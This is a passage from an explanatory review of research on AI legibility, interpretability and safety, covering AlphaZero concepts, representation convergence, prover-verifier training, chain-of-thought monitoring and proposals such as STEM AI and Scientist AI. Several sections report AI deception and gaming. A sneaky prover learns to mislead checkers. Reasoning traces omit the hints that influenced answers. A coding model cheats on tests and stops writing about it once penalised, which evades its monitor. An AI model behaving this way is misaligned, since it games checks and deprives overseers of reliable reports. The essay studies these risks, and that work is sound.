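Together they improved from 25% to 46%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without that weakness.

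Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose eight times, stayed the same three times and fell twice, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, and the usual formula then gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance alone.

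The cause of the gain is less clear. The new puzzles might have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they didn't test it. When they taught the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which was a good control. The equivalent control for people would have been a second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions.

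Even if the gain came entirely from the concepts, it shows only that the grandmasters learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves, not that they could explain them. Schut and colleagues write that it isn't immediately clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. They worked with some of the best players in the world, in a game that people have studied for centuries and in which both players can see all the pieces. A self-taught chemistry system might have concepts that its users could not pick up from a few examples.

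### Do different learners reach the same concepts?

If every good learner ended up with the same concepts, people would have a better chance of understanding systems that did not learn from people. The evidence from AlphaZero is mixed. When McGrath and colleagues retrained it from different random weights, human concepts appeared at similar times in training and in similar layers.

AlphaZero's opening moves varied much more between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main third moves that experts consider about equally good. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero gave one of these moves a probability of around 90%, and in the other two it strongly favored the alternative. Its range of first moves also narrowed over training, from the equivalent of an even choice among 20 moves to an even choice among about seven. Among human players the range widened over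 time, from little more than one usual first move before 1800 to the equivalent of nearly four by the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues caution that the human records come mostly from experts, while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes, much more broadly, that AI models converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable, whatever their design and whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we perceive is only the shadow of an underlying reality. A photograph of a dog asleep on a sofa and the sentence "a dog is asleep on a sofa" both record the same scene, so a model that learns enough from either kind of data might come to represent the world in the same way.

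In their main test, Huh and colleagues gave a vision model a set of photographs and a language model the captions, then compared the ten items that each model represented as most similar to a given one. If the two lists shared four items, the overlap was 0.4. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with vision models. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, and they acknowledged that it was unclear whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or real disagreement.

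Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even when they have nothing more in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that the first model's photograph of a dog might be paired with the second model's caption about a bridge. Any similarity that remains after shuffling can't come from the content, so a real match has to score well above it. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared in global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of all the items. The overlap between neighbours remained, meaning that models still tended to place the same items close together, though not at similar distances.

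Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the global convergence. A comparison of two models can test many pairs of layers and keep the highest score. Shi and colleagues show that correcting this maximum can remove the growth in global scores, so global convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes it hard to conclude that models agree locally and disagree globally.

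Another objection is that much of the similarity must come from the models' shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that untrained ones, with random weights, were more similar to each other than trained ones were. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer. Two models can evidently represent a question in much the same way and then reason about it differently, so similar representations of the question are of limited help to someone trying to follow a model's reasoning.

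The training data matter at least as much as the measurements. Most of the models in these comparisons learned from text that people wrote or photographs that people chose to take, and people wrote the captions too. Two models could both represent dogs as similar to wolves because the animals are alike, or because people describe them as alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that finding a shared statistical model does not justify Huh and colleagues' further inference to a single underlying reality.

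Comparing the two Go networks that DeepMind trained in 2017 would be a cleaner test, because they had the same design and only one learned from human games. If their lists of similar positions overlapped far more than those of two untrained copies, that would be evidence of convergence without shared human data. The result would still apply only to Go, where the rules and the board are the same for every learner.

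### Training a model to write solutions that people can check

Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded it for explaining its moves. Language models do write out their reasoning, but whether that trace is readable is a separate question from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If a student guesses an answer and then writes a neat proof, the proof is readable but unfaithful. Rough notes in a private shorthand could be faithful even though no one else can read them.

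In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied how easily people could judge the solutions that models from the GPT-4 family gave to school mathematics problems. They began with a model that had learned from human-written mathematics. Rewarding it only for correct answers made it much more accurate, but its solutions became very different from human ones, and people with limited time found them harder to judge.

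Their remedy is to train two models against each other. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, judges them.

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using a balanced mixture from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In its helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
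3. The new solutions go into the mixture, and the verifier trains again.

Any solution that fits the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, wrong for a sneaky one) must get a higher reward than any solution that doesn't. One such rule gives a solution that fits a reward of 1 plus the verifier's score, and gives any other solution 0. A sneaky prover would get 1.9 for a wrong solution that the verifier rates at 0.9, 1.2 for a wrong solution rated at 0.2, and 0 for a correct one. To get a high reward, the helpful prover needs both a correct answer and an explanation that the verifier can distinguish from a convincing wrong one.

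Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of this game, a stable outcome exists exactly when the verifier can accept every helpful solution and reject every false one. The proof assumes that the verifier commits to its strategy first and that the prover can be any function. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so the theorem explains the design but doesn't guarantee that it works.

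The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds of training. People also became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones, although the training used no human ratings. At least in this study, solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check.

The helpful prover became more accurate than the original model but stayed less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. It narrowed in later rounds, so it isn't clear how large it would be with more training. DeepSeek saw a similarly small drop in performance when it discouraged the language mixing seen in R1-Zero.

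The method needs problems with known answers, so it can't yet train a model to explain a result that nobody has checked. It also produces a sneaky prover that is increasingly good at misleading people. Kirchner and colleagues point out that the method doesn't address faithfulness, because their measure of legibility doesn't depend on how the prover arrived at the solution.

### Are traces still readable after heavy reinforcement learning?

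Models since R1-Zero have had far more reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, so their traces are a better test of whether reasoning drifts from human language. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 reasoning models. Many wrote partly unreadable traces and then gave clear final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. The traces were less readable on harder questions, where a person would most want to check them.

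The unreadable parts may still have contributed to the model's answers. When Jose made one model continue from only the readable parts of its trace, its accuracy fell by 53%. But when he sampled many traces for the same question, the less readable ones were no more likely to be correct. This is evidence against the idea that the model had found a more efficient private language, which Silver and Sutton would expect of a self-taught system. The unreadable text could be partly a by-product of training that persisted because nothing discouraged it.

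These findings depend on who is reading. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently and that many use a strong language model as the judge. A strong model can miss gaps in the reasoning because it fills them in, but a weaker reader gets stuck there. People mostly need legible traces from systems that are better than they are at the task, so a weaker reader is the fairer test.

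*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts off a reasoning trace before the answer, hides the original problem, and tests whether another model can predict where the reasoning is going. Given "The tickets cost 4 × 9 = $36. Sam's change is 50 −", a reader should predict an answer of $14. The test doesn't require judging the trace's style. A version in which a model reads its own traces could help detect a private language, because a model that used one should understand its own traces better than other models do. Prediction is a narrow measure, though. A reader can guess the end of a simple calculation without being able to say whether the method was right, and may fail to predict where a surprising proof is going even if the proof is perfectly clear.

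### Readable traces that leave out the real reason

Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has a complete record of how a model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic worked around this problem by adding a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is A. If the model switches to A when it sees the hint, the hint almost certainly influenced its answer, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

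Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The traces that left it out tended to be longer than the others and were usually fluent, so they would have passed most readability tests. More reinforcement learning on correct answers made the traces more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

These figures probably make ordinary traces look worse than they are. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, just as a person can be swayed by a professor's opinion without noticing, but it may have no such shortcut on a long calculation. Korbak and colleagues make this point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited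 amount of computation before it produces the next token. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard enough tasks the trace therefore serves as working memory, and some of the real reasoning has to pass through it.

This makes traces useful for monitoring, in which a person or another model reads them for signs that the system intends to do something it shouldn't. Traces only have to reveal such plans often enough for the reader to catch them, so they don't have to be completely faithful. In a 2025 OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues used one model to read the traces of another that was learning to program. The model learning to program sometimes cheated by making its code pass the tests without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its trace that it was going to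 do so. The monitor caught much more of the cheating when it could read the traces than when it saw only the model's actions.

Baker and colleagues then penalized the model for traces that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it, which made the traces less informative. Prover-verifier training carries less of this risk because it rewards the solution a model presents to readers. Developers could in principle train only that final explanation to be clear and leave the model's private reasoning alone.

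Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile for several reasons. Heavier reinforcement learning could make reasoning traces less readable, since a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on readability. Direct training on the traces could teach a model to hide things, as it did in Baker's experiment. New designs could let models reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. That fits the paper's warning, but a decline in one model doesn't show which of these factors caused it.

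## Safety arguments and evidence on trust

A model that can predict what its readers will notice can mislead them more easily. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed building powerful AI systems that know as little as possible about people. Others think a system without human concepts will misunderstand what people value.

### The case for avoiding models of humans

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argued for avoiding human models. They distinguish what people would want after reflection from what people approve of with limited time and information. A model of humans mostly captures what people approve of.

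One safety argument for AI systems that do not model humans is that audits of them are more reliable. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city, and engineers first test it on invented cities. Its designs look sensible and come with good supporting arguments. The designs are probably good if the system knows nothing about the engineers, but if it has learned what they like, the designs may look good because they match those preferences.

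Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Assume that half of all designs are good.

| System | Good designs that look good | Bad designs that look good | Chance that a good-looking design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no model of its judges | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Models its judges | 95% | 60% | 61% |

Looking good multiplies the odds that a design is good by nine in the first case and by only about 1.6 in the second. The second system could make up for this by producing better designs, but about 85% of them would have to be good for its good-looking designs to be as reliable as the first system's. Kumar and Garrabrant argue only for the direction of the effect, so its size in practice is still unknown. A system may also learn to fool its judges without studying them, as the sneaky prover in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment did.

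Avoiding models of humans would not completely solve the problem, because engineers who reject a bad system will build and test another. If every system they build is bad and each has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten passes. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure towards fooling the judges, because it acts only when engineers revise the system, not throughout the system's own search for an answer.

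Their other main argument is about bugs. A programmer who gets a plus or minus sign wrong could make a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal. That seems much worse if the goal is based on a detailed account of what people value than if it is to solve puzzles. If a system is designed to promote what people value, outsiders could also try to influence it by threatening those things. And if a system goes wrong in some other way, a good model of human psychology would help it find security holes that people had overlooked, hide its activity or manipulate its operators.

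Kumar and Garrabrant also mention two more speculative risks. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts. They think modeling people increases the second risk only slightly.

They concede that doing without models of humans is hard:

- People's preferences are the main source of information about what would be useful. Without them, someone has to turn a vague request into an exact specification, and such specifications usually leave out something that people care about.
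- Many tasks involve people anyway. A transport network has to suit its passengers, and even a set of abstract puzzles reveals something about whoever wrote it.
- Solving a well-defined problem, such as proving theorems, doesn't automatically make the future better.
- Copying some aspects of human thought may be the best way to perform well.

They conclude that developers should either model people very well or not at all, and should decide early which to do. They want more practical work on the second option, which they consider neglected. They suggest, for example, that a system trained in computer-generated environments is less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on human text and video.

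### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger describes a system of this kind, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). It would train only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. Hubinger expects a system without a model of humans to be much less able to trick people and perhaps less likely to develop goals of its own.

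He also sees several problems. An extremely capable STEM AI could still come into conflict with people, because resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. The plan depends on catching such goals before they develop. A system that reasons only about its permitted problems might also create a second system that reasons about the outside world.

Even a safe STEM AI would have limited uses. It might help cure major diseases, but it couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because that requires thinking about people. Hubinger worries that it could leave the world more vulnerable by producing technology that makes powerful AI easier to build but no safer.

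AlphaTensor and AlphaGeometry come closest to the proposal, but each handles only a narrow kind of problem. A developer who adopted the proposal today would give up human text, which the model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts almost certainly learned from.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in February 2021. By then, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding models of humans was oversight. He thought researchers might eventually be able to tell whether a network was reasoning about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether its reasoning about people was aimed at helping or manipulating them. A ban on modelling people at all would then be easier to enforce than a ban on modelling them for bad purposes.

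Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to detect in a system that models people. But he thought that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task, whatever the source of its training feedback. A system that answers physics questions needs little information about people, even if people trained it, while one that sells products needs a lot.

Garrabrant replied that in the leading safety methods, people judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. In iterated distillation and amplification, for example, people use AI helpers to break a problem into parts, a new system learns from the result, and the process repeats. Human judgements about good reasoning contain information about the judges, even when the problem is in physics. Shah accepted this point and guessed that such oversight might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold and in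 a sales system by perhaps 1%, though he said he had made up the tenfold figure.

Feedback from readers can make an AI system's reasoning easier to follow, but it also teaches the system about those readers. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI systems to be readable without learning about people.

They disagreed more about whether the plan could work. Shah thought it would be far easier to learn general reasoning from people than to discover it through something like evolution. Garrabrant said he was mostly setting that difficulty aside, but acknowledged that such a search also carries a safety risk, because the resulting system might reason in ways nobody understands.

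Shah also expected STEM AI to become riskier as it became more capable. A system somewhat smarter than people would struggle to deceive them if it knew nothing about them. A vastly smarter one with its own goals might seek more resources, and could then learn about people very quickly. He judged the approach with human feedback to be more than a hundred times as likely as STEM AI to work as a complete plan. Garrabrant himself gave STEM AI only a small chance of making the world safe on its own, but he wanted people to study it because none of the alternatives satisfied him.

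The evidence since then supports Shah on capability, because the most general reasoning systems were all first trained on human text. It is weaker evidence against Garrabrant's concern about oversight, especially now that OpenAI has reported a decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

### What a system loses without a model of humans

There is also a more general argument that avoiding models of humans reduces performance. Suppose a system could behave in about a million ways, but its users want only one. Identifying it takes about 20 bits of information, because each bit halves the number of possibilities. A rule against large side effects might supply five bits, which would leave more than 30,000 possibilities. A system with all 20 bits would have a lot of information about what its users want, and that information is a model of humans.

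A developer who avoids such models therefore ends up with a less useful system, and competitors may not make the same choice. The plan seems to require either a worldwide agreement or a developer so far ahead that it can accept the loss of usefulness.

This argument is strongest for open-ended requests. A personal assistant without a model of its users would lose most of its value, while a theorem prover would lose little, because the only information it needs about its users' wishes is the statement to be proved.

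### Inferring what people want from what they do

Assistants often have to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the rewards that would best explain someone's choices. It usually assumes that the person understands the situation and chooses well. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can mislead a system. If someone stands in a bike lane without noticing it, the system might infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

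The standard method estimates P(R | ζ), the probability of rewards R given a person's observed behaviour ζ. Rane and colleagues instead estimate P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the person's simplified picture of how the situation works. The system then jointly infers what the person wants and what they have noticed.

In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building. Suppose we watch her on three days. On two of them the bakery is reachable only through the building, and she goes to the restaurant. On the third the way is open, and she goes to the bakery. Assume that people choose their favourite 95% of the time when they think they can reach both, and that half of people don't realize the building is unlocked. If we start with no idea which she prefers, the two methods give very different answers:

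- An observer who assumes she knows about the building concludes that there is only a 5% chance she prefers the bakery.
- An observer who allows for her not knowing puts the chance at about 91%.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how badly a system can perform if it ignores the person's picture of the situation:

performance gap ≤ [γ × R_max / (1 − γ)²] × d

R_max is the largest reward, d is the greatest difference between what an action does and what the person thinks it does, and γ measures how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times larger. The formula gives the gap's maximum possible size and doesn't estimate its usual size.

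The experiment tested this idea in simple mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks contained notches that a person could walk through but might not notice. In the hardest case, a simulated person preferred the pink goal but overlooked the notches, and so reached it in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

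One hundred people then watched the same routes and judged each walker's preference. Of these, 70% were right in the hardest case and at least 98% in each of the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's, but each figure rests on only four cases. The instructions told participants that notches are hard to see and that walkers might not be paying attention to them. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when someone suggests it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

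In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone tries to align their values. The maze experiment supports a slightly different claim. The successful program represented the notches correctly and allowed for a person who didn't understand them. It needed a model of human concepts but did not have to use those concepts in its own reasoning.

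Kumar and Garrabrant worry about such a model. A system that can work out what Alice has overlooked can help her find the bakery, but it could also use that knowledge to exploit her oversight. In this example, removing the knowledge that makes manipulation easier would also remove the benefit.

### Do human-like similarities help a system learn values?

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether a system learns people's values better if it judges the similarity between actions as they do. If a household robot takes some candy and its owner objects, we want it to conclude that it shouldn't take a purse either. It will do so only if it treats the two acts as similar.

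In a simple version of their theory, a program has received ratings y₀ and y₁ for two actions and predicts the rating of a third as

prediction = c(y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + p)

where c is the similarity of the new action to each old one, p is the similarity between the old ones, and σ² is a constant. Suppose the ratings are −2 and −4, σ² is 1 and p is 0.5. If people would put c at 0.8, the prediction is −3.2, a clear warning. A program that puts c at 0.2 predicts −0.8 and may go ahead.

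The experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. For each of ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness, 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were. A learning program then made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received people's ratings as rewards. Its measure of how similar the actions were came from one of 20 language models and stayed fixed throughout. Finally, it chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

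Programs whose similarities were closer to people's generally chose better among the new actions. The correlation between representational alignment and average rating was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.23 for enjoyability. For difficulty it was −0.24, although Wynn and colleagues report no significant effect. They suspect that the difficulty of an action depends too much on the individual for a shared human representation to help.

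The results were weaker while the programs were still learning. For morality, more human-like programs earned higher average ratings but made slightly more choices rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these were rated just under 50, and that the more human-like programs made far fewer very bad choices.

In a control experiment, they compared people's similarities with similarities based only on the length of each description.

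| Similarities given to the program | Low-rated choices out of 1,000 when learning morality | Low-rated choices out of 1,000 when learning length |
|---|---|---|
| People's judgements | 38 | 72 |
| Length of the description | 594 | 31 |

Human-like similarities therefore help with human values but not with everything, as we would expect from Wolpert's theorems. But length is an easy baseline to beat. People may also have judged two actions similar partly because both seemed wrong, in which case the similarities already contained some of the moral information.

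The team also gradually moved each language model's similarities towards people's, and performance improved. Compared with the correlations, this is better evidence that alignment itself helped. In separate simulations, programs with very low alignment did worse than one that ignored similarities, so a badly mismatched prior was worse than having no prior.

The effect nearly vanished when nine chat models chose the actions themselves. Most made fewer than one immoral choice on average, and the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training to follow human preferences. Human-like similarities may matter most for systems without such training, or for values the training hasn't covered.

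Both lines of research turn values into numbers. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that a single reward score loses the hierarchy among values. For example, a score for punctuality wouldn't show whether someone cares about it only as a form of respect. The ratings in Wynn's experiment also came from English-speaking internet users in the United States and covered only one category of moral question.

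### "Learning the prior"

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to use human assumptions without relying on a network to acquire them. His "Learning the Prior" (2020) deals with cases where a network must answer questions unlike those it trained on. Suppose every husky in a collection of labelled photographs stands on snow. A network might learn to identify huskies by the snow, and nothing in the training data would show that this was a mistake.

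In Christiano's scheme, a computer searches for a written set of background assumptions, z, that maximizes

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where people supply both kinds of probability. The first term is how plausible they find the assumptions, and the second is how well those assumptions predict the known labels y for the photographs x. "Huskies look like wolves" and "huskies are dogs on snow" might fit the photographs equally well, but people would find the first far more plausible. They then use the winning assumptions to label a sample of new photographs, and a network learns to imitate those answers. The network no longer has to guess how the old examples extend to the new ones, because people have made that judgement.

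The scheme is harder to apply to harder questions. The assumptions needed to forecast an economy could fill more pages than anyone could read, so people would need AI helpers to judge them and would have to trust those helpers. A powerful search for text that people find plausible could also find something persuasive and false, which is the audit problem again. The final system can only be as good as the predictions people make with the assumptions, even if a network would have found a better pattern on its own. Christiano presented the idea as a sketch, without an experiment.

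He later worked with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on eliciting latent knowledge, the related problem of getting a system to report what is true instead of what a person would say. That problem is central to the next proposal.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would explain people without imitating them. They object to imitation because people have goals and sometimes lie. A model that learns to continue human text learns to play many kinds of people, including some who would deceive others to protect themselves, and developers can't anticipate every prompt that might bring out such a character.

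The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories of what caused the observed data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. The system weights each theory by how well it predicts the data, multiplied by a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory. If two theories fit equally well and one is three bits shorter, the shorter one gets eight times the weight. This prior is a general preference for simplicity, not a specifically human one, although much of the data would come from people.

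The system treats a written statement as evidence that someone wrote it, and assesses separately whether it is true. Suppose a company would call its product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it weren't. If the two cases start out equally likely, the company's announcement that the product is safe raises the probability of safety only from 50% to about 55%. A system trained to imitate company announcements would continue to call the product safe.

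Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals and very few ways to affect the world. It would output only probabilities, and its training would have a single correct solution, so it could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. They expect more computing power to bring it closer to that solution and so make it safer.

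Kumar and Garrabrant's worries would still partly apply, because a system needs a detailed model of humans to explain why people lie. Scientist AI's safety therefore depends on its having no goals, not on its ignorance of people, and developers would have to verify that it has none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and the language used to state theories affects which ones count as simple. A user could also ask for help with a weapon, or turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it.

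In the short term, Bengio and his coauthors plan to adapt an existing model into a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from another system's proposed action and blocks the action if that chance is too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. Because this version would start from a model trained to imitate people, it would lack the main advantage of the long-term design, which is training from scratch. Bengio founded a non-profit organization, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and its central claim, that such a system would stay free of goals as it became more capable, still needs testing.

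### Trust given and trust deserved

Wynn and colleagues suggest that people trust systems with human-like representations more because they can better understand what such systems learn. Their experiments didn't measure trust, and more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the answers the user accepts, 87.5% are right. The system then adds friendly explanations, and the user accepts 76 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The user now trusts the system more, but only about 81% of the accepted answers are right.

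Human features can raise people's trust in a machine without making it perform better. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley tested 100 people in a driving simulator. Participants trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice.

Readable explanations can have a similar effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave participants advice from an AI system about as accurate as the participants themselves. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

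Working well with a system is also different from trusting it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The Overcooked experiments also showed that an AI does not necessarily need human data to be a good partner.

These experiments varied a system's appearance, explanations or training partners, not whether it reasoned as people do. They are therefore only indirect evidence about human-like reasoning, though they are good evidence that people can trust a system for bad reasons. To test Wynn's suggestion, researchers could give people two equally accurate systems that differ in representational alignment, then count how many of each system's right and wrong answers people accept.

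### How far proof can replace trust

A persuasive style has no effect on a proof checker. If a checker replaced the human judges in the transport example, almost no bad designs would pass, whether or not the system had a model of humans. This would be the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, but only for properties that someone has stated formally. A proof could show that two trains will never be on the same stretch of track if the signals work as specified, but not that the line goes where people want to travel.

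Engineers have used proof in this way for important software. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched the specification. The work took about 20 person-years, and the proof assumed that the hardware behaved correctly. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this labor, but the proofs would still depend on such assumptions.

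Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, extend the idea to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions meet the specification in that model. If this worked, people would still have to trust the world model and the specification, but not the AI system that chose the actions.

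Even in mathematics, people have to check that a formal statement means what they intended. "Do not harm anyone" is much harder to formalize than a theorem, and any serious attempt would need a lot of knowledge about people. If an AI system wrote the specification, people would still have to judge whether it looked right, so the audit problem would return. They would usually have less to read, since a specification can be much shorter than the system it governs. But anything harmful that the specification failed to rule out would pass verification.
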